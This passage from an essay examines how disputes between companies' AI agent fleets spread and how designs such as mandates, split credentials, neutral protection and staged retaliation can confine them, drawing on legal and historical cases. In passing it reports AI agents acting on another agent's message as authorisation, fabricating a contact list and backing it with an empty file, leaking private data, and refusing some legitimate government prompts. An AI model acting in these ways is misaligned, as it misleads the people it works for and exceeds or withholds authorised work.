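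In the model, these fights always end unless one side really is aggressive. Each exchange is another chance for a mistake to start a fight, so the more exchanges there have been, the weaker current hostility is as evidence that the other side is aggressive. Suppose B initially puts a 5% chance on A being an aggressor, and 1% of friendly acts look hostile. If the first act looks hostile, B's estimate rises to 84%. If B instead sees hostility at the 24th exchange, the estimate rises only to 20%. If that is low enough for B to risk a friendly act, the fight ends.

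With a 5% rate of mistakes, B would reach the same point at the fifth exchange. Rarer mistakes therefore start fewer but longer fights, because each apparent attack looks more deliberate. For the same reason, when an operator boasts that its agents are reliable, their accidents look more like attacks.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that the mathematics is the same if, instead of misperceptions, a small fraction of a normal group are extremists who always attack. So a few badly configured agents in A's fleet could keep restarting a quarrel that the other agents and both managements would like to end.

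The long fights depend on limited memory. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that a side that knew its act had been misread would try to correct the misunderstanding. Companies keep logs, so A and B should be able to trace a quarrel to its first late payment much more easily than two ethnic groups can trace a feud, but only if somebody checks the logs. An agent that sees the status "blocked" and blocks B in return has no more memory than the players in the model.

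### Collective liability and medieval merchants

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson makes the general case for punishing groups in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). An outsider often can't identify a wrongdoer, but the other members of the wrongdoer's group can easily identify, watch and restrain that person. Punishing the whole group gives them a reason to do so.

This argument fits an operator very well, since A can inspect and restrain its agents and B can't. It is weaker where the punished group has no such control. An unrelated company that uses the same model as A can't inspect A's agents, so blocking that company gives nobody a useful incentive, except perhaps the model's developer.

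Merchants in medieval Europe used a system of this kind, which the economic historian Avner Greif calls the *community responsibility system*. If a merchant from one town failed to pay a merchant from another, the creditor's town could demand that the debtor's town make him pay. If the debtor's town refused, the creditor's court could seize the goods of any merchant from that town within reach. The debtor's town therefore had good reason to compensate the creditor and recover the money from the debtor. Merchants could lend to strangers they might never meet again, as long as they knew where the strangers came from.

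The system combined Fearon and Laitin's two equilibria. Towns policed their own merchants, and the threat of a wider sanction gave them a reason to do so. The debtor's town had a chance to act first, before anyone seized an innocent merchant's goods.

According to Greif, the success of trade eventually undermined the system. As towns grew and trade spread, it became harder to check where a merchant came from and easier to borrow under a false name. Seizures interrupted trade more often. Rich merchants, who could borrow on their own reputations, grew tired of answering for the debts of poorer neighbours. England's Statute of Westminster of 1275 forbade seizing one man's goods for another's debt within the realm.

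False names are an even bigger problem with fleets, because an operator that wants to escape liability can quickly open new accounts that make its agents look unconnected.

Greif's rich merchants could complain that they lost their own money because someone else defaulted. A has no such complaint if B stops filling the purchasing agent's orders because the data agent cheated, since the purchasing agent has only A's money and A bears the loss for what its own agent did. The punishment is unfair to A's customers, who may lose a service that depended on B's servers, and to B's staff, who may lose the commission on a sale. They could not have prevented the breach, so punishing them does not deter anyone.

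Blanket sanctions also weaken the incentive to behave well. If B closes the purchasing agent's account whatever the agent does, A gains nothing by keeping that agent honest. Once B has ended all 50 dealings, it has nothing left to threaten, and A has little to lose by escalating. Members of a punished group may also unite against the punisher, although Chen's experiments found no consistent effect of this kind among AI agents.

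### When exclusion is a precaution

B might exclude the whole fleet as a precaution, without wanting to punish anyone. If one of A's agents corrupts a database, others with the same model and prompt might do so too. This reason for exclusion is stronger for agents than for merchants from one town.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A's agents share a flaw that makes each of them misbehave in 20% of months. Without the flaw, each misbehaves in 1% of months. One breach raises B's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 10% to 69%, which is enough to justify pausing the other dealings if a breach could do serious damage.

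But B should also look at how the other agents behaved. If the remaining 49 had no breach that month, the chance of a shared flaw falls below 1 in 10,000, since 49 flawed agents would almost never all behave well for a month. B can thus justify a precautionary ban most easily for new agents, or for rare and serious failures that ordinary dealings don't reveal. Unlike a punishment, which lasts as long as B wants it to hurt, the ban should end once B has the evidence.

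### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' accounts and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because agents don't look at its advertisements.

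On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. The judge also ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The order covered all of Perplexity's agents, whichever customer they were shopping for. It did not stop those customers from shopping on Amazon themselves or bind other companies that make shopping agents. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

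On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside and sent the case back. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's reasoning, a customer who gives the assistant a task on Amazon is the one accessing Amazon's computers, not Perplexity. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claims under federal and Californian computer-access laws. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The ban is no longer in force, though Amazon's suit isn't over.

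Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about whose agents these were. Amazon treated them as one fleet with Perplexity as its principal. On the appeals court's view, they look more like tools belonging to many separate shoppers, so one shopper's misconduct would be a poor reason to exclude the rest. But the ruling is narrow: it interprets two laws about access to computers and does not oblige Amazon to accommodate the agents. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, quotes the judges as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

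Amazon objected to how all of Comet's assistants used its site, not to one agent's offence, so an order against all of them matched its complaint.

### The US government and Anthropic

The American government's dispute with Anthropic began over two uses of the company's models and spread to nearly everything it sold. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

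On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, who heads the defence department, announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A federal court in California later described this as a "secondary boycott", because it applied to companies uninvolved in the dispute and to business unrelated to defence. After his announcement, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

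On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling permits much less than the government had announced (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

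| Who would stop using Claude | February announcements | After the two rulings |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Yes, within six months | Yes, the Pentagon may remove it |
| Contractors, in Pentagon work | Yes | Yes, the Pentagon may forbid it |
| Contractors, in other work | Yes | No |
| Other federal agencies | Yes, all of them | No general ban |

The government's own lawyers had already backed away from the widest version of the designation at issue in California. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the court there that contractors could still use Claude in work for other agencies or private customers. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon, unless the department separately told them not to.

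On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely.

In some respects this was a customer dropping a supplier, since the Claude models the Pentagon removed had been working for it. No agent had attacked anyone. Still, the government treated the conduct of one version of Claude as evidence against another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly to defend the exclusion, although national security users had a separate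 version called Claude Gov. The refusals are some evidence about Claude Gov, because the same company trained both, but a model with different safeguards would not necessarily refuse the same prompts.

The two courts differed partly over whether the exclusion was a precaution. The California court did not believe that the government feared sabotage, because days before the ban Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and contract talks continued afterwards. The Washington court found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. The majority held that the company's motives did not matter for that purpose.

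The decision also rested partly on a mistake, because the department's original assessment assumed that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. The government has since abandoned that claim. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports the California court's finding that Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding if given the chance to respond. Anthropic got no hearing before the government announced the ban, whereas medieval creditors had to complain to the debtor's town before they seized a stranger's goods.

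Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The blacklisting could also harm contractors, who had no say in the restrictions that started the dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude in government work risk breaching their contracts or having to interrupt their services.

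## Arrangements that keep a dispute confined

Anthropic and the Pentagon had no agreement on how far a dispute between them could spread, and narrowing the exclusion to mostly military work took months of litigation. A and B can agree on limits before they quarrel. Two of the six designs below apply within A's fleet. A can reserve the decision to fight for one person, and it can give each agent a narrow mandate. The other four govern A's relations with B and rely on contracts or courts.

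To judge these arrangements, it helps to ask whether each one stops A's dispute from becoming the dispute of all its agents, stops other agents from joining one agent's quarrel without orders, stops B from treating one agent's act as A's own, and leaves somebody able to make peace.

If the data agent accidentally corrupts B's database, A should still pay for the repairs, or it will have little reason to control its agents. A good design keeps that obligation but stops B from treating the accident as A's decision to fight.

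### Reserving the power to open hostilities

Vattel argued that only the sovereign should be able to start a war, because otherwise any citizen with a grievance could start one. A principal can apply the same rule by telling its agents that only a named manager may open hostilities. But an agent can misread an instruction, so the principal would do better to make hostile acts impossible without the manager's approval.

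Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a *conjunction clause* in *Law at the Speed of AI*. The clause splits the credential that an action requires into shares held by different parties. The action goes ahead only when enough of those parties have approved it and contributed their shares. They compare the clause to a tiger-shaped bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander held one half and the ruler the other, and the halves had to match before the commander could mobilise 50 or more armoured troops. If beacon fires signalled an emergency, the commander could act alone.

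The data agent could hold one share and A's manager the other, so that cancelling an order or locking B out would require both. A could also copy the beacon exception and let an agent cut B off from files that B is deleting.

A threshold like the 50 troops is riskier. If each of A's 50 agents may withhold 2 from B without approval, together they can withhold 100, the full amount originally in dispute. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe the same flaw in a case where an agent authorized to buy one item delegates the job to two others. Each has permission to buy one, so together they buy two. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the common allowance before it acts. Checking and reserving must happen in a single step, so that two agents can't both take the last of it. A's 50 agents therefore need to share one allowance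 for unapproved pressure on B.

Software can restrict only the actions it can detect. It can hold a cancellation until the manager approves it, but it may not detect deliberate delay.

Reserving the decision for management does not stop downward spread, since a manager who can approve one hostile act can approve 50. It may also make upward attribution worse, because once B knows that only A's management can start hostilities, it will read every hostile act as management's decision, even one caused by a software fault.

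Under this design, the manager who gave permission can still make peace by withdrawing it. But Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing an agent's permission does not cancel a request it has already submitted. Suppose that a second before the truce, the data agent tells a shared server to lock B out, and the server doesn't reply. A can stop the agent from trying again but doesn't know whether the lockout happened. A should check with the server and tell B about the request, because B may otherwise mistake a late lockout for a broken promise.

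Reid and colleagues warn of a similar problem with agents that start other agents. If A shuts down an agent, the helpers that agent created may keep running unnoticed. They recommend that a shutdown order pass automatically to every helper, and that helpers expire after a set time in case the order doesn't reach them.

### A mandate for each agent

Blycha and colleagues propose an *agent workforce mandate*, a document that records what an AI agent may do, which responsible person it must ask to decide on anything else, and how its principal retires it. Part of the document is in a form that software can check.

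Under such mandates, A's data agent would deal only with B's data department, and its purchasing agent only with B's server sales. Each would have its own memory, login and budget, so the purchasing agent would never read the note that B had cheated the data agent. If it found out anyway, it could do nothing about the data feed.

Several other proposals from 2026 could also help confine a dispute. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a helper should get only the tools, data and contacts its task requires, rather than inherit everything its parent could reach. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) would give agents their own identities so that they don't impersonate the people they work for. Reid and colleagues want identifiers detailed enough to distinguish two copies of the same agent, with a named owner for each. Such identifiers would help B too, because B could block the data agent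 without guessing which of A's other agents were involved.

Ordinary permission systems leave out much of what a mandate contains. OAuth is a common standard that lets one program grant another limited access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an OAuth permission can let an agent read files without recording what the task is for, who may receive the results or when the task ends.

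A mandate can also lose details when it is translated into permissions that a system enforces. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the software turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service would then deliver the summary to Bob, even though it checks the permission correctly. A's mandate to "pay B for servers" could similarly become a permission to make or stop any payment to B.

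Separate permissions also fail if an agent without permission can get another agent to act for it. Security engineers call the second agent a *confused deputy* if it complies because it assumes that somebody approved the request. For example, the data agent can't cancel a server order, but it can ask the purchasing agent to. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent check its principal's current authority each time it does something sensitive, and never accept another agent's message as proof. The OpenAI agent that took a colleague's "GO" for authorisation would have failed that check.

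The agents' memories have to actually be separate, because instructing agents to keep information apart doesn't work reliably. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

They also describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Those models are old now, but an empty file called "evidence of B's breach" could start a dispute in much the same way. Denying the purchasing agent access to the folder would prevent this.

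There is some evidence that external rules restrain a model better than it restrains itself. Blycha and colleagues report two Australian tests of "governance harnesses", software layers that check a model's sources and refuse risky questions or pass them to a person. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino tested one on four leading models, and it improved all four over about 12,600 responses. In an earlier test of a simpler harness on ten models, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates shrank from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9.

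These results suggest that A could replace the model behind an agent without losing control of the agent. But the harnesses checked single answers to questions put to a government adviser, and Kereopa-Yorke and Praino exclude agents from their recommendations. An agent that acts for days has many more ways to get around a rule. Blycha and colleagues treat the best combination of controls as an open empirical question.

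Mandates probably prevent sideways spread better than any of the other five designs, because they keep other agents from learning about a dispute and from having the means to join it. They only slow downward spread, because A's management can rewrite them. Changing 50 mandates with different owners takes longer than editing one shared prompt and gives more people a chance to object.

If A separates what its agents can read, nobody may see their combined effect. If ten agents each put slight pressure on B, every owner can truthfully say that their agent did nothing unusual, and A's management may never learn what B experienced. A can avoid this by letting its auditors read the records of all the agents. Blycha and colleagues would also attribute each helper's acts to the person or company behind the agent that created it, even after the helper no longer exists, so A could not escape responsibility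 by deleting it.

Mandates can also leave A with no one who can settle the whole dispute. The data agent's owner has authority to promise that payment for the feed will resume, but can't promise anything about servers. Blycha and colleagues propose a *master mandate* for the whole organisation, which sets out reporting lines and information barriers. A could also use it to name the person who may settle on behalf of every agent.

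### Separate companies

A could go further and put the data agent in one subsidiary, A-Data, and the purchasing agent in another, A-Servers. *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) describes two ways the law separates a company's property from its owners' property. *Defensive asset partitioning*, which includes limited liability, protects the owners from the company's creditors, and *affirmative asset partitioning* protects the company from the owners' creditors.

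Suppose A-Data owes B 30 for the corrupted database but owns only 10. B can collect 10, and limited liability protects A from paying the rest. If A itself owes B money, B may be able to seize A's shares in A-Servers, but A-Servers' own creditors have first claim on its servers. A supplier can therefore deal with A-Servers without keeping track of all of A's disputes.

Hansmann and Kraakman consider this second protection the essential one. Without any special law, a company could obtain limited liability by having each of its creditors agree to claim only against the company. But to protect itself from its owners' creditors, it would need an agreement from everyone to whom any owner might ever owe money. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017), which challenges the theory, concedes that it has "achieved unrivaled supremacy among business law scholars".

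Courts sometimes disregard the division. They may *pierce the corporate veil* and make an owner pay if, for example, the owner used the company for fraud or treated its money as their own. Bankruptcy courts can also pool the assets of related companies whose affairs are too entangled to separate. B can always argue that A was itself careless, which doesn't require a court to disregard the division.

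In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a taxi injured a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which Carlton held shares, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that this arrangement was not enough to make Carlton pay personally. But it distinguished this from a claim that the ten companies were really parts of one larger business, which could make that business liable. If A-Data and A-Servers share an orchestrator, a bank account and a system prompt, B has good evidence that they are parts of one business.

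Splitting its agents among separate companies can also make A careless. The earlier cap on connections costs A 1 and prevents a 10% chance of damage of 30. If the data agent's company owns only 5, A would lose just 0.5 on average without the cap, so it won't buy it. A will buy it only if the company has more than 10 to lose. B should therefore ask for enough capital or insurance, or for a guarantee from A, before it deals with a small subsidiary. Algorithmic corporations would raise the same problem if A gave each agent its own.

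Separate companies confine debts much better than they confine hostility. A's management can still order both subsidiaries to stop trading with B, and B can refuse to deal with anything A owns. The division also makes the dispute harder to settle, because an agreement signed by A-Data does not bind A-Servers. A can promise that both will comply, but doing so is some evidence that A runs them as one business.

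### Protecting neutrals

American labour law limits whom a party to a dispute may pressure. A union may strike against and picket the *primary* employer, the one with which it has the dispute. It may not coerce a neutral employer to stop doing business with the primary one. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the rule, gives the example of a union in dispute with a dairy in its guide *Secondary boycotts (Section 8(b)(4))*. The union may picket a grocery store to ask customers not to buy the dairy's products, but it may not ask them to boycott the store. Anyone harmed by unlawful pressure of this kind can sue the union for damages.

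A and B could write a similar rule into their contract. B could then act against the data agent but could not punish A's customers or other companies that use the same model. A rule like this would have prevented much of the harm that the American government's announcements threatened to do to military contractors.

However, the rule would not protect the purchasing agent if A and B copied it word for word. Under the *ally doctrine*, a company loses its neutrality if it and the primary employer are really a single employer, which the Board judges by factors such as common ownership, common management and shared operations. All of A's agents have one operator, so all of them would count as parties to the dispute, and dividing them among subsidiaries might make no difference. A and B need their own definition, which might treat an agent as neutral if it has its own mandate and takes no part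 in the dispute.

Under the doctrine's other ground, a company becomes an ally if it does work that the primary employer would not have sent it but for the strike. An agent might take part in a dispute in the same way. Suppose B suspends the data agent and A tells the purchasing agent to fetch the same feed through its own account. B may then suspend the purchasing agent too, because it is doing the data agent's work. This loophole matters more for agents than for factories, because A can reassign the work in one line of text. According to the NLRB's *Hot cargo agreements*, employers may lawfully agree in advance not to take on such work. A could put the same promise in the purchasing agent's mandate.

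The law also deals with places that the primary employer shares with neutrals. The owner of a building site can reserve one gate for the employer in dispute. If everyone respects the arrangement, the union must confine its picketing to that gate. The Board presumes picketing at a shared site lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It takes place only while the dispute is located at the site.
- The primary employer is carrying on its normal business there.
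- The pickets stay reasonably close to where the dispute is.
- They make clear with whom they have the dispute.

B can build such gates in software. It could give the data agent its own network address and login, slow down or close only that entrance, and attach a notice that names the data contract. The purchasing agent would use another entrance, which would stay open. If the data agent ever used the purchasing agent's login, A would have broken the arrangement, and B could reasonably act against both agents.

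When neutrals work on the primary employer's own premises, a separate gate protects them only if their work is unrelated to the employer's normal operations and would not require the employer to curtail those operations. In 1959 a union in dispute with Phelps Dodge picketed a gate that the company had reserved for contractors who were building dust-collecting equipment to meet New York's air pollution rules. The Second Circuit held in *United Steelworkers of America v. National Labor Relations Board* (1961) that the law prohibited this picketing. According to the NLRB guide, contractors who maintain the employer's machines get no such protection, because routine maintenance is part of normal operations.

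B could apply the same test to A's 49 other dealings. B might fairly suspend an agent that rents the servers on which A processes B's feed, because that work is related, but not an agent that sells B accounting software. This seems fairer than a test of ownership, though B will need A's help to find out what each server is for.

Protection for neutrals stops B from imposing common liability on the fleet. It doesn't stop A from sending more agents into the fight, but any agent that joins loses its protection, which gives A a reason to hold it back. It doesn't affect who can make peace. Its main drawback is that B may have too little leverage if it can close only one gate, especially when A can buy similar data elsewhere.

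### Limits on retaliation

The World Trade Organization allows retaliation to spread, but only in steps. If a member wins a case and the other side still does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to suspend some of its own trade obligations towards that country. According to UNCTAD's *Dispute Settlement*, a United Nations training course, the member starts in the sector of the breach. It moves to another sector under the same agreement if retaliating in the first is impracticable or ineffective, and to a different agreement only if that is also impracticable or ineffective and the matter is serious enough. The suspension must be equivalent to the harm, and it ends when the breach does. Under the WTO's dispute rules, members should also not link complaints about distinct matters.

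For A and B, the sector could be the data feed, and the same agreement could cover all their data services. If A refused to pay after an arbitrator ruled against it, B would first suspend the feed. B could then suspend other data services and, as a last resort, server sales.

A small party may need the later steps. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case about American restrictions on online gambling, but limiting imports of American services would have hurt the islands far more than the United States. In 2007 WTO arbitrators therefore allowed them to suspend protection for American intellectual property worth up to $21 million a year. Similarly, if A can easily replace a small supplier's feed, the supplier's only effective threat may be to suspend another product it sells A that A can't replace.

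How severe a suspension should be depends on its purpose. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that inducing compliance is the general purpose in WTO rulings, but that restoring the balance between the two sides carries more weight in setting the level of suspension. A penalty that only restores the balance is a weak deterrent. WTO sanctions also don't make up for harm done before the WTO authorizes them, so a country can profit from a breach while the case goes on.

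Delay has a similar effect on A. Suppose that 1 due next month is worth 0.6 to A today. In the earlier example, A gained 4 by breaching the data contract and then lost 2 a month. Those future losses are worth 3 to A today, so A will breach unless B can threaten it with a further loss worth at least 1. The server purchases are worth 6 a month to A, so losing them from next month on would be a loss worth 9 today, which is more than enough to deter the breach.

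But if B must wait for a ruling, the threat shrinks by 40% each month. A could also gain 2 by cheating on the server purchases just before they close. Allowing for that gain, the threat is worth about 1.5 after a three-month wait and 0.9 after a four-month wait. A gradual sanction can therefore deter A almost as well as an immediate one, but only if the arbitrator rules quickly.

Keeping a dispute confined also requires an arbitrator who can finish the case. From December 2019, the WTO's appeals body had too few judges to hear new cases, so a country that lost a case could block the ruling by appealing it. A and B should name a replacement in advance in case their arbitrator drops out.

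Limits on retaliation slow a dispute's spread both downward and sideways, if software prevents agents from skipping a step. They give A time to explain an agent's act before B responds elsewhere, though B can still attribute the act to A. They also make peace somewhat easier to reach, because B has to lift its sanctions once A complies, even if the two managements aren't talking to each other.

### Separate contracts

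A and B can also give each dealing its own contract, with its own procedure for disputes. They should then leave out any *cross-default clause*, which makes a default under one contract count as a default under others. Such clauses are common in loans, where a borrower that misses a payment to one bank may also default on its loans from five others, even if it has paid them on time.

Lenders do this because a missed payment may mean that the borrower is running out of money, and no bank wants to be the last to ask for its share. But A isn't short of money. It refuses to pay for the feed because it thinks the feed is incomplete, so B can infer very little from the refusal about whether A will pay for servers. The two companies could agree that insolvency, or failure to pay an arbitrator's award, counts as default everywhere, while a bill that A disputes in good faith does not. They should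 also bar B from deducting a disputed data bill from A's prepaid balance for servers.

Reid and colleagues recommend that contracts between companies whose agents deal with each other name the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and a period in which either side can cancel a large commitment. They note that this works only at human speed. Agents can do a lot of damage while an arbitrator reviews the case, so the contract should also require both sides to keep meeting their obligations in the meantime. A could pay the disputed sum into escrow, and B could keep delivering the feed.

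Fifty separate procedures would be expensive. If a case costs each side 3 and the disputed sum is 2, nobody will bring one, and the side that bears the loss may be tempted to retaliate instead. Two arbitrators might also disagree about whether B's systems were down on a given afternoon. It would be better for one arbitrator to cover all 50 contracts and decide each case separately.

Blycha and colleagues suggest three levels of contract. A head agreement covers relations between the two companies and all their agents. Second-level contracts cover particular kinds of business, and third-level contracts cover individual agents with unusual powers or risky tasks. An agent-level contract can list what the other side's agents may ask for, so that software rejects any other request and logs the refusal.

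Confining a dispute to one contract removes the deterrent that linkage supplied. In the example above, the data contract alone fell short by 1, and the threat to the server purchases covered the gap. A deposit can replace that threat. Suppose A loses its deposit if the arbitrator finds a breach, which happens in four cases out of five. A deposit of 2.1 is enough to deter A if the ruling takes one month, but the deposit has to be 5.8 if the ruling takes three months.

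A can't use the money while it sits in the account. But a deposit has an advantage over linkage, because the arbitrator can return it after a mistake, whereas months of lost trade can't be recovered.

Separate contracts confine legal claims. A is a party to all 50 contracts, so an agent's breach counts as A's, but only under the contract concerned, and a settlement covers only the contract it names. The contracts don't stop A's management from ordering every agent to obstruct B, or one agent from joining another's dispute.

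### Confining the fight but not the peace

Most of these designs confine a dispute by dividing something, and each division makes it harder for anyone to settle on behalf of the whole fleet. A can avoid this by letting only one agent fight B, in one dealing and with a manager's approval, while making any order to stop apply to every agent at once. Wartime Britain did something similar when it kept trading some goods with its enemies but let only the government sign the peace.

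The mixed design combines parts of the others. Inside its fleet, A uses conjunction clauses, individual mandates and a master mandate that names the peacemaker. It also signs a head agreement with B that protects neutral agents, sets the steps for retaliation and provides for deposits. Under that agreement, a settlement signed by the named officers binds every agent on both sides, including those of any subsidiary.

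Suppose B's feed arrives incomplete on a Monday. The data agent asks for permission to withhold payment, and A's manager grants it for that contract alone. The disputed sum goes into the neutral account. On Tuesday the purchasing agent, which has not been told of the dispute, orders servers through its own channel, and B delivers them. Two weeks later the arbitrator finds that a fifth of the feed was missing, and the companies agree on a discount. A's manager signs the agreement, the data agent's permission to withhold payment ends, and A sends B a list of any unresolved requests.

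Such a settlement is more reliable than one that all 50 agents must keep, because only the data agent had the means to fight.

If A orders the purchasing agent to end hostilities against B, the agent learns that there were hostilities. A can avoid this by withdrawing permissions instead of sending a message. In the system that Blycha and colleagues propose, withdrawing a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, and the agents don't have to cooperate or even know. A would still have to deal separately with any agent that joined the fight with a permission of its own.

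B has less reason to trust the arrangement than A does, since it can't see A's mandates. Blycha and colleagues propose that each side's software sign a record of which version of the contract it applied and what it decided. Comparing the two records would reveal any mismatch. For most acts the comparison happens afterwards, so it would help B prove that A had broken the limits but wouldn't stop A from breaking them. It also works only if both companies adopt the system.

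The design also cannot stop A's management from deciding on a fleet-wide fight. It can only make that decision slower, easier to prove and more expensive. A manager who can always make peace is easier to pressure, so A could require a second signature for large concessions while still letting one person order a ceasefire.

The mixed design is a poor choice when a problem extends beyond one dealing. If B is cheating under ten contracts, or if A's agents share a flaw that could damage all of B's systems, treating each case separately wastes time. The head agreement should therefore allow either side to pause other dealings briefly in an emergency, and require that side to justify the pause to the arbitrator within a day or two.

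For ordinary commercial disputes, though, it answers the four questions better than any single design. The table shows how each would work for A and B.

| Design | Downward spread | Sideways spread | Upward attribution | Who can make peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved power to open hostilities | Not stopped | Stopped for acts that need approval | May get worse, since hostile acts look deliberate | A's manager |
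| A mandate for each agent | Slowed | Mostly stopped | Reduced, since B can see which agent acted | Nobody for the whole fleet, unless a master mandate names someone |
| Separate companies | Not stopped | Not stopped | Mostly stopped for debts, unless a court looks through | Each company for itself |
| Protection for neutrals | Discouraged | Discouraged | Not stopped, but B must spare uninvolved agents | No change |
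| Limits on retaliation | Slowed | Slowed | Not stopped, but A has time to explain | No change, but sanctions end when the breach does |
| Separate contracts | Only legal claims confined | Only legal claims confined | Limited to one contract | A, one contract at a time |
| Mixed design | Slowed, and a breach of contract | Mostly stopped | A pays for damage, but B's response stays in one dealing | A's named officer, for the whole fleet |
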